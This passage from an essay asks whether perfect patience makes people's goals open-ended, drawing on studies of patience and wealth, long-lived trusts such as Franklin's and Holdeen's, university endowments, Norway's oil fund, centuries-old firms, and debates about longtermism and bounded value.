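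The most patient third of participants ranked 6 to 7 percentiles higher in the wealth distribution than the least patient third, and the difference stayed about the same from 2001 to 2015. It was worth about 215,000 kroner ($33,000), roughly half the median person's wealth. Patience predicted wealth about as well as education did, and about half as well as parents' wealth did.

Patient people might be richer because they stay at school longer or have richer parents. After the researchers accounted for 70 other factors, including income, school grades, parents' wealth and attitudes to risk, about three-quarters of the association remained. They see this as suggestive evidence that patient people are richer partly because they save more. They could not prove it because nobody can randomly assign patience.

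Wealth might also make people patient. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues, who tested 13,629 people in 61 countries, raise the possibility that some impatience comes from not having enough to meet immediate needs. The Danish researchers can partly address this with an additional survey, in which 2,548 people born in the early 1950s answered questions about patience when they were 18 to 21. Even this crude measure was related to their wealth about thirty years later.

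The results support the second premise, since impatience does seem to leave people with less, but they support the third much less. A patient person with bounded goals saves in her thirties because she will need a pension, and someone who wants unlimited wealth saves then too. To tell them apart, we would have to see who stopped saving once the pension was safe. The association between patience and wealth was near zero among the poorest, who probably could not borrow any more however impatient they were. At the 95th percentile of wealth, it was about three times the average. That may mean that patient people at the top had more ambitious goals, but larger incomes to save from could also explain it.

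The experiment measured patience over eight weeks, a much shorter period than the horizons that matter here. Taken literally, the choices implied that participants discounted money at 39 to 51 percent a year on average. At 40 percent, a pound in thirty years would be worth about 1/24,000 of a pound today, and saving for a pension would make little sense. Epper and colleagues sensibly rely on how the test ranks people and put little weight on the rates. Nineteen percent of participants saved every block in all five choices, so the test could not distinguish those who were fairly patient from those who did not discount at all.

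### Greed and high standards

*Greed and adolescent financial behavior* (2016), by Seuntjens and colleagues, found in a survey of 3,899 adolescents that the greedier ones had more income but also spent more, saved less often and were more often in debt. Greed here means a tendency never to be satisfied and always to want more, which is as close as psychologists come to measuring an open-ended want. If patience made wants open-ended, we might instead expect greedier people to be unusually careful savers.

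They resemble the garden collector who plans only to the end of December and takes every plot her credit allows. If saving is any guide to how far ahead they look, long horizons can hardly have produced their wants. But the finding also suggests where the third premise might be true. A greedy adolescent who became patient and stayed greedy might well save a great deal.

Adults may behave differently, and teenagers seldom have much to save. Still, research on gambling has similar findings. *Hungry ghosts eat casino chips* (Weller, 2025) cites earlier studies that linked greed to impulsiveness and risk-taking. Casino games lose money for the player on average, so someone who only wanted to maximise their expected wealth would avoid them, even though taking risks may look like maximising.

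Other research seems to find the opposite. According to *Is maximizing a bad thing* (2017), by Zhu, Dalal and Hwang, "maximizers" think more about the future consequences of their actions. They also have more savings, intend to save more, discount the future less and care more about guiding the next generation.

Psychologists, though, use "maximiser" in a different sense, for people who look for the best option when others would settle for one that is good enough. Such a person may still want very little, like Schmidtz's careful searcher for a small cottage. Zhu, Dalal and Hwang also proposed that thinking about the future explains why maximisers save more, which is different from claiming that it makes people want more.

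The two studies suggest that careful, forward-looking people are often not the insatiable ones. Both are correlational, so neither shows how changing a person's planning horizon would affect their wants.

### A question that would separate the two accounts

Researchers could get closer to an answer by combining the lottery with the pill. They could tell half of their respondents to expect 80 more years of healthy life and the other half to expect 800, then ask each person how much money she would want if it reliably earned 3 percent after inflation.

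Someone who wants to spend $100,000 a year, and whose savings earn 3% a year, needs about $3.02 million for 80 years and $3.33 million for 800. If her wants are bounded, the longer life should raise the amount she asks for by only about a tenth. If respondents with 800 years ahead of them asked for a thousand times as much, the longer horizon would have changed what they wanted, or at least what they could imagine wanting. They might think of projects that few people would begin with only 80 years to live, such as planting a forest and waiting for it to grow old.

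The researchers would also need to ask about risk. A person with 800 years ahead has more time for a war or a bad investment to ruin her, and she might ask for ten times as much as a reserve. The guaranteed return is meant to remove that motive, but respondents may not believe in it, just as readers may not believe that Slote's house seller risks nothing by waiting. She could also still name any sum without giving anything up. A better version would require a sacrifice for each larger sum. For example, she could do an hour of dull work for a slightly better chance in a lottery with real prizes, though no researcher could afford the largest ones.

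## Trusts, endowments and firms built to last

Nobody can give a survey respondent 800 years to live, but a founder can set up a fund or firm that might last that long and write a planning horizon of centuries into its rules. If patience makes goals open-ended, such institutions should keep growing until something outside them gets in the way. If the limits lie in what people want, at least some founders should choose a stopping point even with centuries available. So when an institution stops growing, we need to know whether it stopped because of its purpose or because of the law, the people in charge, costs or accidents.

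### Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant, died in 1797. He left more than £600,000 and land that brought in about £5,000 a year. In his will, he told trustees to reinvest the income from most of this until every child, grandchild and great-grandchild alive at his death had died. The descendants living at that point would then divide the fund.

Estimates of the final sum ran from £14 million to more than £19 million. At 5 percent a year, £600,000 would grow to the lower figure in about 65 years and the higher one in about 71. The family challenged the will, but the judges in *Thellusson v Woodford* upheld it in 1799, and the House of Lords agreed in 1805. According to a chapter of an old legal textbook, *The Rule Against Accumulation*, a founder could then accumulate income for as long as the law let him tie up property. That limit was roughly the lifetime of people already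 living plus 21 years, and Thellusson had kept within it.

Parliament responded with the Accumulations Act 1800. It made later founders choose a shorter period, such as 21 years after their own death, but did not apply to Thellusson's will.

The last of the relatives he had in mind died in 1856. At 5 percent, £600,000 should have grown to about £10.7 million in those 59 years, but the costs were so heavy that his heirs received little more than he had left. In 1859 the House of Lords had to settle a dispute over who the heirs were. *Peter Thellusson's Will of 1797 and Its Consequences on Chancery Law* (Polden, 2002) traces the lawsuit over the will, which lasted more than half a century and helped to inspire Dickens's *Bleak House*.

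The law limited how long Thellusson's fund could grow, and expenses limited how much it grew. His purpose apparently had no limit, since he named no sum that would be enough. This fits the argument's third premise fairly well. But patience alone cannot explain the will, because someone who did not discount the future would have given his grandchildren as much weight as their descendants. Thellusson gave his grandchildren less, as Keynes's purposive man would have done.

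### Franklin's two centuries

Benjamin Franklin planned further ahead than Thellusson and asked for less. In 1789 he added a codicil to his will leaving £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. Two friends had lent him the money to start his printing business, and he wanted the cities to make similar loans to other young tradesmen.

*The Franklin Trust* (Vierling, 1923) reprints the terms. The managers had to lend the money at 5 percent to married men under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship. Franklin calculated that each fund would hold £131,000 after a hundred years. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works, such as bridges and baths, and lend out the rest for another century. After that second century, each fund would hold £4,061,000, which the city and the state would divide. Franklin ended his plan there, "not presuming to carry my views farther".

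The payment at the halfway point is good evidence that he was not trying to build the largest possible fund. By his own arithmetic, leaving the full £131,000 invested would have produced about £17 million per city. He gave up three-quarters of the final sum so that people in the 1890s could have bridges and baths.

Neither of Franklin's funds did as well as he hoped. Vierling found that Boston's grew by 4.46 percent a year in its first century instead of 5 percent, which left it with about $383,000 instead of $638,000. After the city took its share, about $102,000 remained. This grew by roughly 4 percent a year to $4.6 million in 1991, but prices rose about fifteenfold over that time, so the return after inflation was little more than 1 percent a year. Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, puts the combined value of the two funds at $6.5 million in 1991, against a forecast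 of $36 million.

Franklin wondered in the codicil whether it was a "vain Fancy" to expect the plan to run without interruption. Yenawine blames the managers in both cities, who failed to keep lending the money as Franklin had asked. Economic change also played a part. Boston made its last loan to a young tradesman in about 1886, when few people still served apprenticeships, according to the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993).

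Other people also wanted the money sooner, but judges upheld Franklin's schedule. In 1958 the Massachusetts legislature voted to give Boston's fund to a technical school that the city had created with the first payout. The court refused to end the trust early, because Franklin had meant to provide loans and also to make a gift at the two-hundredth anniversary. In 1977 legislators proposed giving the money to Boston University, and the judges advised that this would be unconstitutional.

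When the time was up, the cities and states easily found uses for the money. Stewart reports in *The Philadelphia Bequest* that Philadelphia's share was about $2 million. According to The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin's Donor Story*, $850,000 of it helped pay for a science museum's expansion, including an IMAX theatre.

### Holdeen's thousand years

Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, followed Franklin's example on a much larger scale. He believed that governments should live on the income from enormous funds instead of taxes. Between 1945 and 1955 he set up five trusts for Pennsylvania, meant to last about 500 to 1,000 years. According to a 1996 newspaper story quoted in Mises Wire's *The Future of Freedom Fund*, he put in $2.8 million and expected the trusts to hold quadrillions or quintillions of dollars eventually.

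The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, in *Trust of Holdeen* (1979), set out how the first of them worked. The trustees had to pay one five-hundredth of the income to a Unitarian church association after one year, two five-hundredths after two years, and so on. They would reinvest the rest until 2444. The rising payments make a great difference over such a long time. Suppose a trust begins with $1 million and earns 5 percent:

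| | Value at the end |
|---|---|
| 500 years, no payments | $39 quadrillion |
| 500 years, payments rising by 1/500 of income a year | $210 billion |
| 1,000 years, payments rising by 1/1,000 of income a year | $47 quadrillion |

Holdeen's aim was bounded. In his will he described funds that would accumulate until their income could pay all of a government's expenses. But his trust deeds set a date for the growth to stop rather than a target sum, so the trustees would have had to keep reinvesting long after the funds were large enough.

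In *Holdeen v. Ratterree* (1960), a tax case before a federal court in New York, Holdeen conceded that more than 200 years of compound interest would be harmful if a few private people held the money. He told the judge that the courts would end a trust once the accumulation became excessive. He thought a government could safely hold such wealth, but the judge could not see why.

One of Holdeen's other trusts was due to run until 2936, and the *New York Times* warned in 1961 that it "could ultimately shatter the nation's financial structure". Marginal Revolution's *The magic of compound interest?* (2011) argues that returns may not exceed economic growth in the long run, so a trust could be enormous by then and still be small relative to the economy. Holdeen's $2.8 million was less than a hundred-thousandth of America's yearly output in 1955. If it paid nothing out and grew as fast as the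 economy, it would be the same share of yearly output after a thousand years. If it still paid nothing out but grew 1 percent a year faster than the economy, it would equal about a seventh of a year's output. If it grew 2 percent a year faster, it would equal more than 2,000 years' output, so returns would have to fall long before then.

The courts stopped Holdeen's accumulations before they could run their course. After he died in 1967, the church association sued for all the income, arguing that his descendants, as trustees, would gain unimaginable power. A judge ruled in its favour in 1977, and the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania agreed in 1979, relying on its own 1964 ruling against a 400-year accumulation for Masonic homes. The court held that charitable accumulations had to be reasonable and that Holdeen's had been void from the day he created them.

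By one estimate, the trusts were already worth more than $12 million. They still exist, but they no longer accumulate as Holdeen planned. Grantable's *Unitarian Universalist Association*, a page that collects American tax filings, lists about $8.2 million in payments from five Holdeen funds to the association between 2020 and 2024.

### What the law now allows

England has largely dropped the restriction that Thellusson provoked. The Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 lets most new private trusts accumulate income for as long as they last, which can be up to 125 years. A merchant who copied Thellusson today could plan for much longer than he did. Charities can last for ever, but most new charitable trusts can accumulate income for only 21 years, after which the trustees have to put it to use.

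In the United States, each state makes its own rules for family trusts. South Dakota lets them last forever and Nevada for 365 years. But these rules may not reflect what rich people want. *From Here to Eternity* (2011) points out that Wisconsin, South Dakota and Idaho already permitted perpetual trusts before 1986, when founders had little incentive, and probably little desire, to create them. Congress then taxed transfers that skip a generation, but exempted a certain amount. Money within the exemption can escape the tax for as long as the trust lasts, so a longer trust saves more tax. Most founders apparently became interested in perpetual trusts only after this tax advantage appeared.

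Perpetual trusts may not be secure everywhere. *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts* identifies nine states whose constitutions forbid "perpetuities", including five whose legislatures have passed laws purporting to allow such trusts. American charities can generally last forever, but courts can strike down unreasonable accumulations, as they did with Holdeen's. Federal tax law also requires most private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their investments each year.

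A family trust might grow without limit even if its founder wanted only modest comfort for each descendant, because the number of descendants can keep rising. Suppose she leaves £10 million, it earns 3 percent above inflation, and the number of descendants doubles every thirty years. If the trustees spend the whole return, then after three centuries there will be 1,024 descendants for every one at the start, and each one's share of the capital will be less than £10,000. To keep each person's income steady, the trustees must make the fund grow by about 2.3 percent a year above inflation for ever, which leaves only about £66,000 to spend in the first year.

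### Endowments and equal treatment

Trustees of a university must decide how much of its endowment to spend each year. The economist James Tobin gave the best-known answer in *What Is Permanent Endowment Income?* (1974), where he called trustees "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present". He argued that because they assume the university is immortal, they should have no pure time preference. They should spend as much as they can while leaving the endowment able to fund the same activities indefinitely. If investments return 7 percent a year and the university's costs rise by 3 percent, they can spend about 4 percent of the endowment each year.

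Tobin's trustees have an endless horizon and do not discount, yet they spend all of the return that remains after covering rising costs. Ramsey's planner is just as patient, but at η = 2 and a constant return she would spend only half of that amount and let the fund grow. She gives each generation equal weight and will make later ones richer if investment is productive enough, whereas Tobin's trustees give each generation an equal amount. The two plans would match only if η were infinite. Whether patient trustees accumulate therefore depends on which kind of equality they aim for, and patience does not settle that choice.

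Tobin's rule limits how a university uses the money it has, but not how much more it wants. Tobin expected new gifts to pay for new activities. Harvard already had the largest endowment of any university when it raised more than $9 billion in a campaign that ended in 2018. A university can always find more research to fund, and the range of questions it wants to study can grow as it hires more staff.

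A donor's bounded goal may not limit the institution that receives the money. In the early twentieth century, donors often gave medical colleges funds for research on a polio vaccine. Once a vaccine existed, the donors' goal was complete, but the colleges still had plenty of uses for the capital and could spend it as they wished.

Critics say universities hoard money. In *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?* (1990), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann doubted that fairness between generations could justify saving so much, since future students will probably be richer than present ones. Defenders reply that donors restrict the use of many gifts and that endowments protect teaching and research when other income falls.

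Jeffrey Brown and colleagues tested that last defence in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (2014). If endowments are reserves, universities should draw on them in bad times. After losses, however, universities tended to pay out less than their own policies prescribed, and did not make up for it by paying out more after gains. The effect was strongest when an endowment was close to its value on the day the university's president took office.

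This suggests that the people in charge cause some of the hoarding. A president who wants to leave the endowment at least as large as she found it is thinking about her own term, which may last less than a decade. From outside, her caution looks like concern for the distant future. If it comes from thinking about her own term, a longer planning horizon might make her more willing to spend from the endowment in a bad year.

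### Norway's oil fund

Norway applies something like Tobin's rule to a whole country. Since 1996 the government has put its oil and gas revenue into a fund that invests abroad. At the end of 2024 the fund held almost 20 trillion kroner, or about 3.5 million kroner for each Norwegian. Since 2001 governments have followed a guideline to spend, on average over time, only the fund's expected return after inflation. They first estimated this return at 4 percent of the fund and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017.

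Norway's oil fund has become enormous without anyone setting a target for its size. But it would stop growing in real terms if the oil ran out, the fund earned exactly 3 percent a year after inflation, and the government spent 3 percent of it each year. It would keep paying the same real income, like the fund that maintains the gardener's garden, and would shrink relative to Norway's economy if that economy grew.

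The fund is fairly good evidence that people can plan for distant generations without trying to accumulate as much as possible, since a planner who wanted the largest possible total would object to spending the return. The managers also have to keep the fund's holding in any listed company below 10 percent of the voting shares. This cap keeps the fund from turning its wealth into control, so a planner who wanted power would object to it.

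But it is hard to separate what Norwegians want from what their politicians can agree on. The guideline is a compromise between voters who would like better services now and those who want to save more. Parliament can depart from it, and governments spent more than 3 percent during the pandemic. Norway also has practical reasons not to spend faster, because a rush of oil money would push up wages and prices at home and hurt other exporters. And Norwegians were saving a windfall, so they did not have to lower their standard of living to build the fund. Its size is therefore weak evidence of how much they would sacrifice for future generations.

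### A foundation with a closing date

In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would spend about $200 billion by the end of 2045 and then close. Its founders had previously expected it to continue for some time after their deaths. Gates said there were too many urgent problems for him to hold on to money that could help people now.

A closing date does not prove that a foundation's founder is impatient, because a foundation that will close can spend more each year until then. With $100 billion and a 5 percent return after inflation, it could spend $5 billion a year forever or about $8 billion a year for twenty years. The better plan depends on what the money can achieve at different times. Someone with no pure time preference might choose the twenty-year plan if she expected poverty to become rarer or later donors to take over. A vaccinated child also benefits for decades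 after the foundation has spent the money.

Gates's closing date does not prove that he will have enough of what he wants by then, either. Eradicating polio is a bounded goal because it only has to be done once, but every generation has new children to protect from other diseases. Gates could reach the date with much of that work left to do and leave it to others.

Some people would like more founders to make the same choice. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?* raises the concern that foundations without an end date may gradually make charity less creative and responsive, and may leave later generations with less opportunity to meet their civic obligations. If this is right, a donor who cared equally about every generation would have another reason to stop accumulating money, because it might do less good when controlled by people she had never met.

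### Firms that stay small

The owners of some of the world's oldest businesses seem never to have wanted much more than to keep them going. Nishiyama Onsen Keiunkan, a Japanese hot-spring inn whose owners date it to 705, has fewer than 40 rooms. A rice-cake shop beside a shrine in Kyoto has sold roughly the same snack for about a thousand years, and its owners said in 2020 that they had declined an offer from Uber Eats.

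The rice-cake shop that declined to deliver food resembles Slote's seller who turns down a better price, although delivery would have taken extra work and might have lowered the quality. An owner who mainly wants to hand on a working shop is like the man who wants his family line to continue, and can plan for any number of generations without needing a second shop.

The Bank of Korea counted 5,586 firms more than 200 years old in 41 countries in 2008, and more than half were Japanese. About 90% of Japan's century-old firms had fewer than 300 employees, compared with more than 99% of Japanese firms of all ages, so the old firms are more likely than others to be large. Their size isn't good evidence of restraint, because most businesses run out of customers, money or energy before they grow much, whatever their owners want.

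Kongo Gumi shows what could happen to an old firm that took larger risks. It had built temples since 578, and one family ran it for most of that time. In the 1980s property boom, it borrowed heavily to invest in land. When prices collapsed, it could not repay its debts, and in 2006 a larger construction company took over the business.

If ambition often ends this way, the oldest firms will be unusually cautious even if most founders were not. Suppose 1,000 firms open in the same year. Half are cautious and have a 0.5 percent chance of failing each year, while the ambitious half have a 1.5 percent chance. After 500 years, about 41 of the cautious firms will remain, and probably none of the ambitious ones. Someone who interviewed the survivors might conclude that people who plan for centuries learn to be content. But the founders of the ambitious firms, which would probably be missing from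 the interviews, could have planned just as far ahead.

The same problem affects the funds. Franklin's trusts are famous partly because they lasted, and we hear less about trusts whose trustees lost or spent the money in the first few decades. Thellusson's and Holdeen's trusts are exceptions, because their founders' ambitions led to lawsuits that left good records.

A business can also survive without restraint. The Mitsui family opened a fabric shop in Edo, now Tokyo, in 1673 and eventually controlled one of the largest business groups in the world. The family had rules to keep its wealth together across generations, and nothing in the business's history suggests that the family was about to stop seeking more. The American-led occupation broke up the group after the Second World War and ended the family's control.

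## Which parts of longtermism are open-ended

Most founders who planned for centuries had one city, family or shop in mind. Strong longtermists plan for much longer, and for everyone who might ever live. They reject pure time preference on principle, and one of their best-known papers counts the lives that humanity loses by not yet having settled other galaxies. Their goal seems open-ended, as the argument's third premise predicts. But patience is only one part of their doctrine, and the goal of settling other galaxies may come from another part.

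### Four assumptions

In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) suppose a 0.1 percent chance that humanity survives for another billion years, with ten billion people living in each century. The expected number of future people is then 100 trillion, more than 10,000 times the number alive today. They cite an estimate that a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids would lower the risk of extinction this century by one in two million. Multiplying that reduction by 100 trillion gives an expected 50 million lives saved, at $400 each.

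The calculation relies on four assumptions about value and choice:

1. Pure time preference is zero, so a life counts the same whenever someone lives it.
2. The value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it.
3. An extra good life makes the outcome better, even if that person would otherwise never have existed.
4. The best choice is the one with the highest expected value, however small the chance of success.

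Longtermism also needs a claim about foresight, because we can seldom tell what an action will do in a thousand years. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a windy putting green, where a golf ball keeps rolling about on the grass but stays put if it drops into a hole. Extinction is a similarly lasting state, and rule by AI systems with bad values might be another. We can predict that these states would last even if we can predict nothing else about the year 3000.

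The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already applied similar assumptions to space in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster of galaxies that includes ours could support about 10²³ people at once. Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling it loses about 100 trillion potential lives. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because the galaxies will last for billions of years and extinction would lose all of that time. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

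### Dropping them one at a time

Suppose ten billion people are going to live well on Earth for the next million years. A fleet could settle a similar planet, where another ten billion would live equally well for just as long. Nobody on Earth would gain or lose. How much the second planet adds depends on which of the four assumptions we keep:

| Assumptions | What the second planet adds |
|---|---|
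| All four | Doubles the total |
| Time preference of 1% a year instead of zero | Doubles the total if settlers arrive now, but adds only 0.005% if they arrive in 1,000 years |
| Average value of a life instead of the sum | Nothing |
| No gain from extra good lives | Nothing |
| Small chances ignored | Doubles the total if the fleet is likely to arrive, but adds nothing if it is a long shot |

Someone who values the future by adding up good lives wants to settle a second planet, then a third and a fourth, even if she discounts later lives. Zero time preference alone gives no reason to settle other planets, because a person can give every century equal weight and still care only about how good lives are, not how many there are.

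Discounting does make distant planets nearly worthless to her. If settlers spread at a steady speed, the volume of space they reach grows with the cube of time, but at a discount rate of 1 percent a year, the weight she gives it shrinks exponentially. The product of the two peaks after about 300 years. She is like the garden collector who takes every plot she can get by the end of December. If she stopped discounting, she would want the distant galaxies too, but only because she already wanted as many good lives as possible.

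Maximizing average welfare instead of total welfare does not always create a stopping point. Imagine a being whose life becomes twice as good whenever its resources double. Someone who wanted the highest possible average would give this being everything and then seek more resources. If the number of people is fixed, dividing the total by it does not change which plan is best. Averaging would create a stopping point only if there were also a limit to how good one life can be.

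Many people doubt that adding a good life is a gain. Greaves and colleagues describe this view as caring about making lives good but not about making good lives. Extinction is much less bad on this view, but they think people who hold it should still be strong longtermists, because climate change or badly designed AI could lower the quality of life for a very long time. *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'* (Southan, 2022) describes the same fallback argument for longtermism, which depends on improving the lives of a large future population. If each life can be good enough, this goal is bounded. Like the villagers with their coal, a planner needs more resources for more people, but she has no reason to keep adding people.

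Suppose someone ignores any chance smaller than one in a million. The asteroid system, which makes a difference in only one case in two million, is worth nothing to her. (Her rule has odd results, since a thousand separate risks of that size add up to about one in 2,000.) She would still settle one planet after another if each attempt were likely to succeed. Her attitude to small chances affects whether she stakes everything on a long shot, but whether she ever stops acquiring depends on how she values extra lives.

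A thought experiment in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) can make patience seem more important to longtermism than it is. MacAskill invites readers to imagine living every human life in turn, from prehistory to the end of time. A review in The Philosopher points out that this presents an obligation to others as an obligation to oneself, so that self-interest and a capacity for extremely delayed gratification would be enough. But a reader who expected to live every life would want the future ones to go well without necessarily wanting more of them. The thought experiment turns extra people into extra years for one person, which most of us more easily see as a gain.

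### Long views with a stopping point

John Rawls rejected pure time preference in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), as Ramsey had, but he did not ask for endless saving. He imagined people choosing a rule for saving without knowing which generation they belonged to, and concluded that each generation should save until society can support just institutions. Once these are firmly established, required net saving can fall to zero, although people must still maintain what they have inherited. He did not think a just society had to be rich, and thought great wealth might even be a hindrance.

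If the return on saving is constant and the elasticity of marginal utility (η) is 2, Ramsey's planner would save half her income forever. Rawls objected that adding up utility across generations could require poor early generations to make heavy sacrifices for much richer later ones. His citizens also care about later generations, but they stop saving once they have reached the kind of society they are aiming for.

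It is less clear how much saving makes institutions secure. If a little more wealth always makes a civil war slightly less likely, Rawls's citizens always have a reason to save more, like the family that can always add another barn. But Rawls asked for firmly established institutions, not certainty, and a finite amount of saving is probably enough for that.

Another bounded view is that we have duties only to people who will actually exist. On this view, we must not leave them poisoned land or a bankrupt state, but we owe nothing to people who will never be born. However, large policies change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. If we burn all the coal, the people alive in 2300 may have worse lives than the people who would have lived if we had left it in the ground. But they would not have existed otherwise, so it is hard to find anyone the policy has harmed. Philosophers call this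 the non-identity problem. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen uses it to question whether the value of a better far future gives us a duty to bring it about.

Thornley's *Summary* of *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) separates claims about how good our actions are from claims about what we ought to do. Greaves and MacAskill connect the two by arguing that we must do what is best when it is much better than the alternatives and requires comparatively little sacrifice. We don't have to ruin our clothes to fetch a child's football from a pond, but we do have to wade in if the child is drowning. In one of their examples, giving £10,000 to make AI safer does as much good as saving 10,000 lives, while the best charities that help people in the short term save about four lives with that money.

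Mogensen rejects the related principle that high stakes make a person's other moral reasons insignificant. Even if Greaves and colleagues are right, their principle has a built-in limit, because each further sacrifice is a greater burden on the giver. A longtermist could therefore keep much of her income, like the planner Arrow described. This limits what she is morally required to do, but she may still hope that someone settles the galaxies.

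### A longtermist who does not need the galaxies

A view of value itself can also have a limit. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, wonderfully happy, at peace, and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. Most people would probably consider this close to the best possible future. But about 10²² stars are within humanity's reach, so for someone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources, a utopia around one star achieves only a tiny fraction of the value possible.

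*Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) announced a written debate on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can. One participant argued that longtermism does not require value to increase in proportion to the number of happy people. If each additional happy person adds less value, the participant argued, the case for longtermism is slightly weaker but far from defeated.

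A simple calculation supports this. Suppose the value of a future with $n$ good lives is

$$V(n)=\frac{n}{n+10^{18}}$$

which can never exceed 1. If common-sense utopia lasts five billion years and each person lives for eighty, it contains about 6 × 10¹⁸ lives and has a value of 0.86. The ten billion lives of a single century are worth only 0.00000001. If humanity will either reach this utopia or die out now, lowering the risk of extinction by one in two million is worth about 43 times as much as that whole century. But settling every other star in the universe could add no more than 0.14.

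Someone with these values would be a strong longtermist with a bounded goal. She would work hard to prevent extinction but have much less interest in expansion. MacAskill similarly writes on his forum page that if value has a low upper limit, and almost every future civilisation would reach it, that is a reason to put survival ahead of making good futures better.

The result depends on how high we set the limit. If we replaced 10¹⁸ with 10⁴⁰, common-sense utopia would again be a tiny fraction of what is possible, and the galaxies would be worth having. But Moorhouse and MacAskill note that such a high limit would no longer match the intuition that made a limit attractive.

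### The price of a limit, and of having none

If value has no upper limit, it can justify extreme gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. If value is linear in resources, the gamble is far better. Philosophers call it fanaticism to prefer a tiny chance of an enormous good to a certain, modest one. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who funded longtermist causes, said in 2022 that he would take the collector's bet with the whole world at stake.

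The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard it is to avoid both fanaticism and excessive caution in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). Suppose you are certain to get a good future, and someone offers to make it ten times as large if you accept a 0.1 percent chance of losing it. The offer seems worth taking, and so does the next one on the same terms. If you accept 20,000 such offers, you have about one chance in 490 million of getting anything.

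Someone who accepts every offer is called reckless. If she refuses one, she is timid, because she gives up an enormous gain to avoid a very small extra risk. Her only alternative is to say that each step is an improvement but the last position is not better than the first, which makes her preferences inconsistent in the usual sense.

The longtermist with a limit of 1 is timid. If humanity could count on 10²² good lives, she would have 99.99 percent of the maximum, so she would refuse a one in 5,000 risk of losing those lives, however many more she could gain. This is much easier to accept than recklessness, but it means some huge gains would count for almost nothing.

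Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. One is that our choices can depend on remote events that we cannot affect. Suppose the longtermist applies her limit to the whole universe, and astronomers discover a huge number of happy aliens whom nobody can ever reach. Like the builder in a world full of cathedrals, she would then value humanity's contribution almost linearly, which would give her a reason to start gambling with humanity's future.

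She could avoid this by limiting only the value that humanity adds, but then she has to decide how good and bad lives combine. If they cancel out before she applies the limit, a future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough happy ones to balance them has no value. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that adding a utopia around one more star would then make this future mostly great, which they rightly find strange. The forum participant who defended diminishing value also conceded that such views have serious problems.

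Many people will be unsure whether value has a limit. In one example from *No Easy Eutopia*, someone gives equal weight to three theories of value. On the two with an upper limit, common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 times as much as the best possible future, while on the unbounded theory it is worth 0.0001 times as much. The average is about 0.53, so she would give up common-sense utopia only for a gamble with at least a 54 percent chance of the best future. But this assumes the gap in value between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most plausible ways of comparing the theories make that gap larger on the unbounded one. If so, she might act as though value had no limit even though she thinks it probably does.

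Patience does not settle any of these questions, because someone who does not discount can be reckless or timid.

### Whether thinking further ahead changes what people want

So far we have assumed that each longtermist's wants stay fixed, but thinking about the distant future might change them. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023), a post mainly about AI, describes a way this could happen. A person starts with many separate values and comes to see them as special cases of a simpler, broader one. A child who likes winning games may grow into an adult who wants large-scale achievements. Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism, whose supporters begin with ordinary moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about total welfare.

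Patience could then produce an open-ended goal indirectly. To keep her garden going forever, the gardener has to think about water, trade and peace in places she will never visit. She may come to care about gardens everywhere, and that goal is much harder to complete.

One reader of the post objected that someone who loves Alice and Bob has no reason to make this change. She might try to improve the whole economy for their sake, but she should still treat it as a means and keep checking that it helps them. The reader thought people come to value such means as ends because they lose track of why they adopted them. If so, a more clear-headed planner would be less likely to make the change.

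Ngo replied that separate values leave too many questions unanswered. Someone who cares about both honesty and kindness may not know what to do when they conflict, and she could use a broader value to decide. The reader answered that people in this position hesitate and then choose, without a general theory.

Ngo is probably right that people who plan for longer will face more questions they cannot answer with their old values. After a thousand years, the gardener may have to decide whether a garden of artificial plants counts as a garden. But the principle people use to answer such questions does not have to be open-ended. She could decide that a garden is any place where visitors can enjoy living plants, and still want only one garden.

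People do not always move towards broader values. Ngo notes that we rarely feel the need to systematize our taste in food, and that someone who begins by wanting to do good in general may come to care mainly about one cause. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt describes asking twelve groups of people about disgusting acts that harmed nobody. University of Pennsylvania students were the only group in which a majority, 73 percent, tolerated one of the most shocking examples, usually because it did no harm. Working-class adults a few blocks away were often baffled that anyone would ask for a reason. This suggests that the habit of reducing morality to one principle depends heavily on education, though Haidt did not test how far ahead people planned.

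Even if everyone did systematize their values, they might not arrive at the same ones. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks whether human values would diverge if people made them consistent and then pursued them to extremes. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a route through the city and then run to opposite ends of the map. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most everyday cases, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would leave it empty.

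Classical and negative utilitarians can both be perfectly patient, and both reduce morality to a simple principle. But the negative utilitarian's goal has a limit, because there cannot be less than no suffering. She might need enormous resources to end suffering and prevent its return, but her goal would give her no reason to create more happiness.

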